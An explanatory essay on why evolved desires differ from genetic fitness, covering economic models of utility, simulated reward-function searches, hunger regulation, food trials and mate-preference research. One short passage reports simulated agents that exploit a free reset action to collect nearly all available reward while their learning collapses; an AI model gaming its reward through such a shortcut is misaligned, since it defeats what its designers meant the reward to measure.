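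Someone who wants a new car but can't decide whether to spend the money could resolve the conflict by coming to prefer the old car and the savings. Suppose the new car originally had a utility of 10 for this person and the old one 4, and that after the change in preference the old one has a utility of 6 and the new one 3. The utility of having the preferred car seems to have fallen from 10 to 6. But multiplying the later numbers by 100 would describe the later preferences just as well, and would turn the 6 into 600. Schulz concludes that we can't tell from standard economic theory whether such a change raises utility unless something else links the two scales, such as a measurable amount of pleasure.

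The same problem arises with partners. Suppose marriage raises people's fitness by making it beneficial to stay with their current partner. People who made themselves prefer that partner would not necessarily increase their utility, because their preferences before and after the change may have no common scale.

Schulz also points out that selection improves traits by small steps and can get stuck, while a chooser in economic theory picks the best available option. Selection and choice therefore lead to the same results only if fitness and utility rank the options in the same way, comparisons across changing preferences make sense, and the best option reachable by small steps is also the best overall.

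### Measure or target?

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether evolution optimises for fitness. The essay responds to an analogy between evolution and the training of AI systems, but its main example is about moths. A breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale ones, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and breeds from all the pale ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the pale gene leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder was aiming for pale moths, not for high fitness.

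Sotala argues that natural selection works in the same way, except that what it selects for keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths spread in English cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria evolve a toxin and an antidote, lose the toxin once all their competitors are immune, then lose the antidote, and can later evolve both again. On this view, it is more accurate to say evolution selected for dark wings or for the toxin than to say it optimised for fitness.

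A commenter on the essay replies that the traits "are not drawn from a hat". The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines fitness. In the wild, the state of the trees determines which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour spreads. Someone who estimated fitness from how easily birds find each kind of moth could have predicted both the spread of dark moths and the return of pale ones. The idea that evolution was simply aiming for dark moths gives no reason to expect the pale ones to return.

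The reply is convincing about prediction if fitness means expected reproductive success and not the number of offspring the moths actually had. But Sotala is right that nothing in the process aims at high fitness. In Hawk-Dove, we can correctly predict from expected payoffs that hawks will invade a population of doves, and the invasion leaves every animal worse off.

### The sense in which fitness could be "true" utility

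We can therefore call fitness a utility function only in a limited sense. Once a biologist has specified the unit, the surroundings, the behaviour of others and the available designs, they can rank those designs by expected reproductive success, adjusted for shared risks. If the population reaches a stable state and its genetics don't interfere, the designs that persist will look as if someone had chosen them by that ranking. For perception, this ranking is the loss function of the selection reading.

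But the chooser in this account is imaginary. It ranks designs, such as ways of seeing water or a taste for sugar, while a person's own utility function ranks outcomes, such as eating another bowl of ice cream or going to bed early.

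## Why selection did not give people a desire for offspring alone

Evolution shaped how people rank outcomes, so it is puzzling that offspring don't play a larger part in that ranking. Someone who wanted only descendants would still eat, keep warm and look for a partner, because these things would help them have children. They would stop eating once more food no longer helped. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the economists Rayo and Robson (2012) therefore ask why people want food for its own sake.

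*Thou Art Godshatter* rejects the answer that an organism without a separate drive to eat would starve. According to the paper, the organism would eat as long as it valued reproduction and knew that it needed food to reproduce. Most explanations of why people have other desires instead start from what individuals don't know.

### Selection as an employer

In a standard economic model, an owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent). The manager knows more about the daily business, so the owner doesn't dictate every decision but designs a contract that rewards the manager for raising profits. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, takes up a suggestion by Ken Binmore that selection is like the principal and the individual like the agent. The utility function plays the role of the contract.

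An owner has to accept what a manager wants, but selection changes what individuals want, because those with different desires leave different numbers of descendants. Rayo and Robson use "the principal" as shorthand for the long-run result of trial and error.

The analogy is useful because selection and the individual each have information the other lacks. Over thousands of generations, people who liked fatty food survived more often, so a liking for fat carries information about its value that no individual could collect. But the location of game changes from week to week, which is too fast for selection to track, while a hunter can see where the animals are.

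Robson first argues that a utility function lets individuals use such local information. Selection could produce animals that went straight to the best foraging place if that place never changed, but if it changes within a lifetime, an animal that likes certain foods and learns where to find them will do better. Values are also simpler to specify than fixed responses. An animal that may meet any two of 20 foods would need 190 separate instructions about which to take, but only 20 values if it always takes the food with the higher value.

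This doesn't yet explain why the values attach to food, since an animal could try different diets and keep the one that gave it the most offspring. But offspring are too few to learn from, as Robson and Robalino show with two options. Option A gives one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. Someone tries each once and commits to the one that produced more children, tossing a coin if they tie. A produces more children with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so this person commits to A only two times in three. After the trial they average about 1.56 children, compared with 1.67 for someone who simply likes A.

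Robson compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not calculate most positions to the end of the game. It looked some moves ahead and added up scores for the pieces and the position. Such scores can come from the results of many complete games, so they can reflect how much each piece contributes to winning. The pleasure of a meal is a similar score, available long before the meal's effect on the number of grandchildren could be known.

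### Desires that correct mistakes

An agent that could reason about the consequences of eating would not have to learn them from how many children it had. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that even this agent needs a taste for food if its reasoning is faulty.

Their agent makes one decision, such as whether to eat a risky meal. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth *y* whatever happens afterwards. The agent eats if *y* plus its estimate of *p* is greater than its estimate of *q*.

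If the estimates are right on average whenever the agent is undecided, the best *y* is zero. Any taste for food would then sometimes make the agent eat when it shouldn't. In this model, an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it desired only offspring.

But Samuelson and Swinkels think evolution could not have provided such understanding. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but evolving a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error. For simplicity, they assume that the agent must interpret all its evidence by the same rule, even when some of it is much less reliable.

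In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent trusts as much as its impression of *p*. When the two impressions are equal, *p* averages 1/2, which is more than 1/3, so the agent should eat. The best *y* is 1/3, which raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. Perfect knowledge of both options would give about 55.6%.

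A taste makes up for part of what the agent doesn't understand. It need not reflect the average value of the food, or even the average mistake, because it changes behaviour only when the agent is close to undecided. Suppose the true advantage of eating is 0.1 plus half of the agent's estimate. An agent whose typical estimate is 0.6 overrates its meals, since their true advantage is 0.4. It should still enjoy food, because it would otherwise refuse meals worth eating whenever its estimate is between −0.2 and 0. A taste of *y* = 0.2 corrects exactly these cases.

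If the true advantage were 0.1 plus only a tenth of the estimate, the best *y* would be 1, the same as for reproductive success itself. The urge to override an agent's judgement should be stronger when that judgement is less reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can go more than a few seconds without blinking, since people hardly ever have a good reason not to blink.

Agents don't need to value an action for its own sake if they understand that it leads to something they want. For example, people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need a separate desire for courtship.

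The same reasoning can explain why temptation depends on what is in front of someone. A hunter may have good evidence that this week's hunt is too dangerous, but poor evidence that no famine is coming and that a steak already on hand is safe to leave uneaten. One fixed liking for steak would be too strong for the first decision or too weak for the second. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it can be better if seeing an uneaten steak also makes the hunter unhappy. That would push people to eat available food without pushing them into dangerous hunts. On this account, the inner conflict a dieter feels beside a bowl of cashews could have been useful to hunter-gatherers too, so it isn't only a result of modern surroundings.

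### How strong a desire should be

Rayo and Robson let the agent choose an amount rather than just accept or reject. They first consider two ways to get the best choices without any taste for food. An individual born with all the information that selection has accumulated could simply maximise expected offspring. Alternatively, the individual's utility could change with every local circumstance, so that only the best action was ever rewarding. This second individual would be an automaton that never needed to infer anything. Rayo and Robson find neither realistic, and ask what desires would lead to the best choices in someone who reasons about local evidence but lacks the ancestral information.

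Suppose there is a best daily amount of fat, and that fitness falls with the square of the difference between that amount and what a person eats. The ancestral information suggests 60 grams, with a normally distributed error whose variance is 4. The individual's own evidence suggests 64 grams, with an independent normal error whose variance is 12. There is no other information about the best amount.

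The best estimate weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The ancestral figure therefore gets three quarters of the weight, and the individual should eat ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 64 = 61 grams. Using both sources gives an average squared error of 3, compared with 4 for the ancestral figure alone and 12 for the individual's evidence alone.

The individual doesn't know the ancestral figure, but a taste can supply it. If *x* is the amount eaten, *σ* the true best amount and *r* the individual's variance divided by the ancestral variance, a utility function that works is

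*U* = −(*x* − *σ*)² − *r*(*x* − 60)².

The first term is fitness, and the second is a taste for fat that peaks at 60 grams. Here *r* = 12/4 = 3. The individual expects *σ* to be 64, so they maximise expected utility by minimising (*x* − 64)² + 3(*x* − 60)², which gives *x* = 61 grams.

As far as this person can tell, 64 grams would be best for having children. They stop at 61 because they wouldn't enjoy the rest, so by their own estimate they give up some expected offspring for taste. But if they suppressed the taste and aimed only at offspring, they would have fewer on average.

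The strength of the taste depends on how good the individual's own evidence is:

| Variance of the individual's evidence | Strength of the taste (*r*) | Amount eaten (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 62 |
| 12 | 3 | 61 |
| 36 | 9 | 60.4 |

How much a good contributes to fitness also matters. If every error were twice as harmful, the taste would have to be twice as strong to have the same influence. But people would need no taste for even a vital good if they could judge the right amount perfectly. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson make the stronger claim that the individual's "degree of ignorance" about an outcome determines the preference for it. The example supports a weaker claim, that the strength of the taste depends on ignorance multiplied by importance.

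Rayo and Robson apply the idea to someone hiking across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Polar bears frighten hikers more than rivers do, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. An inborn fear of bears serves people well because they rarely have a good reason to approach one, whereas hikers often have good reasons to cross a river and can judge the crossing on the spot. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how precise the inherited information and the hiker's own information were.

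### A simulated animal that needs to like water

The individuals in these models perfectly work out the best choice given their beliefs. Real animals also have to learn what to do, which is another reason for desires to differ from fitness.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated animals on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating removed hunger for one time step and added one unit of fitness. Drinking added none, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step. The animals learned by trial and error which actions led to reward. The locations of food and water varied between simulated worlds, so each animal had to learn them.

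Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They measured how much fitness animals accumulated over lives of 75,000 steps. Many reward functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, which could depend on hunger but not thirst. All of the better ones gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. In the best one, the difference was 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. With much larger rewards for avoiding thirst, the animals drank so much that they didn't eat enough.

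Liking water here is a proxy that makes learning easier. An animal rewarded only for food has to learn that an unrewarded trip to the far corner makes a later meal possible. An animal that dislikes thirst gets a signal as soon as it drinks.

The gap can be much larger. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a simulated bird that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached one, and after it ate, the next worm appeared in a different corridor. Its planning method didn't account for this.

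| What the bird found rewarding | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing what it hadn't done recently | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about worms usually got stuck after the first one. The best reward function gave far more weight to novelty than to eating, so the bird kept checking all the corridors. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding fitness alone would suffice if an animal lived long enough in a stable world and had a learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour. They also note that, as in Samuelson and Swinkels, the extra desires compensate for the agent's limitations.

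These experiments measured fitness by the number of meals, and the researchers themselves searched through reward functions instead of letting the animals reproduce. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by simulating births and deaths. Rewards for food evolved there too, although evolution stopped when food was too plentiful.

A reward that works well in one environment can fail when a shortcut appears. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents with a reward function found by a similar search could use a free reset action. They kept using it and collected nearly all the reward available, but their learning collapsed. Contraception is a milder human example.

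### Why the old desires stayed

In the economic models, agents still want reproductive success as well as food. The models therefore explain why people don't want offspring *alone*, but not why someone might have no desire for offspring at all. Rayo and Robson also admit that several arrangements would have produced the same choices, so the one people ended up with may be a historical accident.

*Thou Art Godshatter* explains that brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No animal could have worked out how sugary food eaten in autumn would lead to offspring the next year. But a reward for the taste could evolve, and it came soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from it.

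When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, which took a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing those rewards with a single desire for inclusive fitness would have meant rebuilding the system. A human engineer might have thought that worthwhile, but selection has no foresight, so it can't keep a half-built system just because the finished one would be better.

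A desire for inclusive fitness alone would also have required a concept that nobody had. Yudkowsky points out that no one had an explicit idea of inclusive fitness before the 20th century, and that biologists took decades more to understand many of the ways behaviour affects it. An ancestor who somehow had the goal without this knowledge would have pursued it badly.

This argument is convincing about inclusive fitness but less so about offspring. Inclusive fitness is an abstract concept, but people can see and count children, and most parents love theirs, so it seems evolution could have given people a strong desire to have as many as possible. Robson's argument about small numbers is that children arrive too rarely to guide everyday decisions, but this shows only that people need other desires as well. A strong desire for children might also have done little to increase births as long as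 people who wanted sex had children anyway.

### Is sex fun by accident?

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities compensate for errors in agents' predictions. But they object to the claim, which they attribute to Samuelson, Swinkels, Rayo and Robson, that utility and fitness are therefore unrelated. If that were true, sex would be fun only by accident. They argue that the errors need not be random. If agents tend to underrate very good actions and overrate very bad ones, utilities that compensate for these errors will make the good actions pleasant and the bad ones unpleasant.

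They are right that the further claim doesn't follow, but Samuelson and Swinkels don't seem to make it. They write that an option with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and that people's powerful urges to flee dangerous animals are no surprise. The criticism applies better to Rayo and Robson's stronger wording about ignorance.

Korb and Brumley also simulated Samuelson and Swinkels's decision with agents that reproduced and mutated. Utility and fitness were positively correlated (about 0.012) when agents underrated an action and negatively correlated (about −0.013) when they overrated it, but both correlations were tiny. The simulations kept *p* and *q* fixed during each run. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial, because if one action is always better, any sufficiently strong liking for it works equally well.

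Korb and Brumley also suggest that feelings guided behaviour before animals could predict anything, and that prediction evolved later. On their account, the early feelings had to match fitness fairly well, because nothing else could keep the animals from harmful actions. In simulations that began with agents underrating an action, its average utility reached 0.84 if prediction started to evolve 150 steps after utility, and 0.63 if both started together. Robson also thinks utility came first, since the brain's reward centres are much older than the parts that people use to plan. If so, the pleasure of sex existed before anyone could reason about babies, so it didn't evolve to correct that reasoning.

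### Evidence and by-products

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Vromen criticises Robson for inventing problems that are easy to analyse and giving no evidence that our ancestors faced them. In one of Robson's models, an individual repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds. Vromen finds it hard to believe that this represents the novelty people faced tens of thousands of years ago. Vromen doesn't claim that Robson's conclusions are false, and defends Robson against the charge that using economic theory to justify economic assumptions is circular.

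Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two such gambles and came within 5% of the best possible payoff. This shows that some animals can handle the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is why they have utility functions. The argument about small numbers of offspring doesn't depend on the gambles, only on the fact that animals eat far more often than they reproduce.

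All these models are designed to identify the best desires, so every desire they include will appear to have a use, even though some may have no use of their own. A love of music, for example, could be a by-product of hearing that evolved for voices.

Even a deliberate search for good rewards can produce rewards with such features. The best reward function in the hungry-thirsty simulations gave an animal twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty. Animals were so rarely in either state that Singh and colleagues left both out of their analysis, though it would be easy to make up a reason for the difference. One of the two reward functions selected in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* slightly penalised dropping things, by at most 0.003 per drop. Across all the candidates, rewarding drops was associated with higher fitness, but among those from a random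 search it was associated with lower fitness. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal foods.

The economists' explanation is therefore more likely to apply to strong and universal desires, such as those for food and sex, than to weak or variable ones. The theory also predicts that, among equally important goods, people should have the strongest tastes for those whose value they are worst at judging for themselves. There is no reason to expect by-products to follow that pattern, so the prediction could help to identify them.

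## Hunger and partnering as stand-ins for fitness

Food and partners both mattered a great deal to our ancestors' reproduction, but the desires for them work differently. Hunger usually reflects a bodily shortage, which a meal can end. The desires grouped under "partnering" don't reflect a shortage of this kind, and there are at least four of them, any of which a person can have without the others. For each desire, it helps to know what starts and ends it, how it tracked fitness in the past and where it no longer does.

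### What starts and ends hunger

The brain learns about the body's energy supply mostly from hormones. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) reports that one part of the hypothalamus combines signals from three of them. Leptin reflects how much fat the body has, insulin reflects carbohydrate, and ghrelin rises with hunger. Ghrelin also excites the dopamine neurons that help animals learn from reward, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. This may be why food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one.

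A drive can also start before a shortage. Animals often eat and drink before they need to, and an experiment on body temperature shows how they can learn this kind of response. Each day the animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their temperature. The drop was large on the first day and had disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

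What makes an animal seek something can differ from what makes it stop. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to work a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Yet when they stopped depended on the total amount of water, whether it entered through the mouth or the stomach. Food seems to work similarly, since injecting it into a vein usually isn't rewarding.

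Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals use taste, smell and texture to estimate what food will do for the body long before they digest it. Some of these estimates may be inborn and others learned. An animal can learn to want a flavour that regularly comes before a rise in energy, and it can revise its estimate if the food turns out to contain less energy than expected. In the past, hunger and taste together kept animals fed well enough to breed, although artificial sweeteners can now mislead taste.

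### Reward as a shrinking gap

Keramati and Gutkin's model makes this precise. Each bodily quantity, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, which is its ideal level. If *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the gaps between the present levels and the set points, the animal's overall drive is

*D* = (*g*₁ⁿ + *g*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*),

where *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces *D*.

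Suppose *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, and the animal lacks only food. The drive is then the square of the gap. If each portion of food raises the animal's energy by one unit, an animal that starts three units short gets these rewards:

| Portion | Gap before | Gap after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 (too much) | 0 − 1 = −1 |

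The animal should stop after three portions, so the same formula explains both hunger and satiety. The model also explains caution about food, because one certain portion is worth 5, while an even chance of two portions or none is worth (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the set points as possible, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. If it valued them equally, the rewards along any path would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that survived a week of starvation and then ate would earn the same total reward as one that ate at once.

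The model has no term for offspring. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets *m*, *n* and the set points, but an animal with poor set points would defend them just as faithfully. So even perfect regulation would track fitness only as well as the set points did.

It is also unclear whether the set points exist in the brain. Some researchers think that a body may settle where opposing influences balance, as a lake's level settles where inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can rewrite such a system mathematically as one with a set point. That defends the formula but weakens the claim that the brain represents a target, because the formula would also fit an animal without one. Better evidence for a represented quantity comes from the brain's reward signals. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*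 applies the model to salt. The dopamine response to salt depends on both the taste and whether the animal needs sodium.

### Eating past the set point

Keramati and Gutkin account for overeating by giving very tasty food a bonus reward that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 2 per portion, the fourth portion in the table is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the animal eats it. The fifth is worth −3 + 2 = −1, so the animal stops after the fourth, one unit above its set point. In their simulations, animals with tasty food also settled above the set point. Because they added the bonus to account for overeating, it describes the behavior more than it explains it.

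The best-known evidence that food can have this effect on people is a 2019 trial by Hall and colleagues. Twenty adults lived in a research ward and ate as much as they wanted, spending two weeks on ultra-processed food (industrially made products, often rich in fat, sugar or salt) and two weeks on unprocessed food. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that the diets were matched for calories offered, sugar, fibre and several other factors. People ate about 500 kilocalories more per day on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kg.

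But the diets also consisted of different dishes. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* gives the example of ravioli and baked cod, and people may have liked the ravioli more. The same review describes a trial in which nine Japanese men ate about 800 kilocalories more per day on ultra-processed food, but the trial was very small and the diets differed in fibre.

Other trials had less dramatic results. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 adults in England spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed national guidelines. They lost about 2.1% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.1% on ultra-processed food. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes a trial in which Preston and colleagues found no significant difference in how much energy 43 men consumed on the two kinds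 of diet, though they had no objective check on what the men ate at home.

A different explanation is that people partly regulate how bulky their meals are. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalyses Hall's data and finds that people on the unprocessed diet chose a lot of fruit and vegetables. Their meals weighed 57% more than those on the ultra-processed diet but contained less energy, about 720 kilocalories compared with 830. Eating speed also matters. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) compared two ultra-processed diets whose textures led people to eat faster or slower, and found that this affected energy intake over two weeks. Processing can't explain the difference, because both diets were ultra-processed.

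Satiety signals respond to ultra-processed food, but not always strongly enough to prevent overeating. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 adults spent 54 hours on each of two equally palatable ultra-processed diets. On the higher-protein diet, their ghrelin was lower after meals and they ate about 200 fewer kilocalories per day. They still had an energy surplus of 18%, compared with 32% on the other diet.

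These trials measured energy and weight, so they show that hunger can depart from the body's immediate needs, but not that it departs from fitness. Someone who expected food to run short in winter would have done well to eat past the set point in autumn, and the extra fat becomes a problem mainly when the shortage never comes.

### Four desires in partnering

Sexual desire often starts with an attractive person or an arousing thought and fades after sex. Before reliable contraception, satisfying it often led to pregnancy. Mate preferences, such as a preference for kindness, don't come and go in this way. People use them to rank possible partners and still have them after finding one. These preferences could have tracked fitness by favoring partners who were fertile, healthy or willing to help with children.

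Attachment grows as two people spend time together and can last for decades. They notice it most when they are apart, and reunion calms it. It probably helped to keep parents together while their children were young, but couples without children can be just as attached. Of the four desires, only the wish for children is about offspring. It may start with a stable relationship or other people's babies and end when people feel their family is complete. Many people feel the other three desires without it, and contraception now lets them act on those desires without having children. Measuring how much this affects fitness requires birth records.

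*The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences* surveyed single women aged 18 to 67 from 147 countries and found that age had little or no effect on most of their partner preferences. If these preferences depended on a woman's current ability to have children, they should change sharply in middle age. We would expect this stability from an adaptation-executer, an organism that acts on evolved dispositions whether or not they currently raise its fitness. But a good partner might help an older woman's existing children or grandchildren, so the finding doesn't prove that her preferences have no effect on fitness.

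### What people say they want

The psychologist David Buss predicted that men and women would differ in some preferences because a woman has to invest much more in each child. He expected women to care more about a partner's resources, and men to care more about signs of fertility, such as youth and good looks. In 1989 Buss reported a survey of over 10,000 people from 37 cultures. Women rated good financial prospects as more important than men did in 36 of the cultures, and men rated good looks as more important than women did in 34.

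In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 14,399 new participants, who described their ideal long-term partner on scales from 1 to 7.

| Trait of the ideal partner | Women's average | Men's average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 | 0.12 |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 | 0.09 |
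| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 | 0.12 |
| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 | 0.27 |
| Good financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 | 0.30 |

The differences that Buss predicted are the largest, but they are modest. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman would value a partner's financial prospects more than a randomly chosen man would about 58% of the time. Both sexes gave their highest ratings to kindness, health and intelligence. The differences varied between countries. For financial prospects, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations in Spain and 0.56 in China. For attractiveness, it was 0.50 in Brazil and slightly reversed in China.

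Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood proposed an alternative, biosocial role theory, which attributes such differences to the roles that societies give men and women. A woman who can't easily earn her own money has good reason to want a husband who can. The theory therefore predicts smaller differences where the sexes are more equal. Walter and colleagues found this for the age gap between partners but no robust effect for the other preferences. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity*, surveyed 3,073 people in 36 countries and also found little evidence that equality shrinks the differences. This counts against role theory but doesn't establish Buss's theory, which makes no prediction about equality.

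### What people respond to

People's stated preferences only roughly predict whom they like. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 traits in a partner. Participants also rated a real person, such as their current partner, on the same traits and reported their romantic feelings for that person. The link between the ratings of a trait and these feelings gives a "revealed" preference for that trait.

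Among heterosexual participants, stated preferences differed between the sexes as Buss would expect, by 0.22 standard deviations for attractiveness and 0.71 for earning potential. Revealed preferences hardly differed. A partner who seemed one standard deviation more attractive got romantic ratings about 0.46 standard deviations higher from men and 0.45 higher from women. For earning potential, the figures were 0.27 for men and 0.28 for women. "Sexy" ranked 23rd of the 35 traits in women's stated preferences but fifth in their revealed ones.

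A person's own list of ideals still had some predictive value. Eastwick and colleagues compared each list with the real person's traits, after removing the part of the match that came from traits nearly everyone wants. A closer match went with warmer feelings (standardised effect 0.19). When they also accounted for how well the person matched the average participant's ideal, the effect of the individual list fell to 0.11, about a third of the effect of the shared ideal. *A Critical Review of the Literature* reports that stated preferences predict interest in hypothetical partners but not in people met face to face.

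The revealed preferences have a weakness too, because the same person rated both the partner's traits and their own feelings about the partner. People in love may see their partners as sexier than they are, so some of the 0.46 could reflect love's effect on perceived attractiveness.

Being attracted to someone also differs from ending up with them. UC Davis reported on another study by Eastwick, of 4,500 blind dates, in which men and women were both slightly more attracted to younger partners, and equally so. In mixed-sex couples, though, the man is usually older. Both findings can be true because two people can't each be younger than the other. Who ends up together depends on both people's preferences and on who else is available, so one can't infer either person's utility function directly from the match.

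### Seeing interest that isn't there

Many studies have found that men overestimate women's sexual interest in them. In 2000, Martie Haselton and Buss proposed an evolutionary explanation, error management theory, which resembles Hoffman's argument about perception. According to the theory, when one kind of error harmed fitness more than the other, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful error.

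Suppose a man loses 9 units of fitness by missing an interested woman and 1 unit by approaching an uninterested one. He should approach whenever the chance that she is interested is above 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. Women risk more by trusting an uncommitted man than by doubting a committed one. *The Relationship Between Men's Self-Perceived Attractiveness and Ratings of Women's Sexual Intent* explains that a woman who trusted an uncommitted man could end up raising a child without his help, so the theory predicts that women will underestimate men's interest in commitment.

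However, these numbers justify approaching, but not overestimating the chance. A man who correctly put the chance at 15% would approach too. To predict a false belief, the theory needs a further assumption, for example that selection could change men's estimates more easily than their willingness to act on a low chance of success.

Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2020), in *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, tested the bias in 3,850 three-minute speed dates among 1,226 students. After each date, both people rated their own sexual interest and the interest they thought the other had, from 1 to 7. For the same level of actual interest, men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did. But this difference fell to 0.03 points once the analysis included the students' own interest in their partners, their openness to casual sex and how attractive they considered themselves.

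In that analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in students' own interest raised the interest they perceived by 0.54 points, while the same increase in the partner's real interest raised it by only 0.08. Both sexes apparently learned little from three minutes of conversation and relied on their own feelings instead. Men were more interested on average, so they perceived more interest. Lee and colleagues, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Just Not That Into You*, suggest that the bias may reflect a broader tendency to assume that others think as we do.

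Roth, Samara and Kret (2020), in *Ultimate and proximate factors underlying sexual overperception bias*, reply that this describes how the bias works but leaves open why it evolved. Testosterone makes male birds sing, but they may still sing to attract mates. Selection could have produced the bias by making men more interested in sex.

Roth and colleagues are right that finding a mechanism doesn't refute an evolutionary explanation. But Lee and colleagues also have an evolutionary alternative, in which men's greater interest evolved because it led to more matings and the misperception was a by-product. Roth and colleagues add that error management theory leaves mechanisms almost entirely unspecified. If so, the speed-dating results can't count against the theory or give it much support.

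Judgments of commitment would be a better test, because the two explanations predict opposite errors. A woman who wants a lasting relationship should overestimate a man's commitment if she projects her own wishes onto him, and underestimate it if error management theory is right.

Some explanations don't involve selection for the bias. *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* lists the influence of the media and limited skill at reading ambiguous cues such as smiles and clothing. The man's state may also matter. Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt (2026), in *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes*, report that sexually aroused men rely too much on global cues when they judge flirting. All these studies concern judgements of what someone wants, so they would not show that desire changes how a face looks.

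### The beetle and the bottle

Some animals make cruder mistakes about partners. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny, with small dents in their wing cases. The bottles were also brown and shiny, but larger, and had rows of small bumps that caught the light. Hoffman has often used these beetles to argue that perception evolved to be useful rather than true.

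Biologists call something a supernormal stimulus if it produces a stronger response than the natural object does. In Tinbergen's experiments, herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. The bottles probably had a similar effect on the beetles, though Gwynne and Rentz watched only a few and didn't let them choose between a bottle and a female.

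A supernormal stimulus shows that an animal responds to a few cues rather than to everything that makes the natural object valuable. If no female was ever too large, there was no selection pressure for an upper limit on the males' taste for size. People's taste for very sweet or fatty food and some of their responses to pornography may have a similar origin.

The beetle may see the bottle's colour, shine and size accurately and still respond badly to them, so a bad response doesn't show that an animal's percepts are false. An animal that consistently prefers an exaggerated version to the real thing must also be able to tell the two apart.

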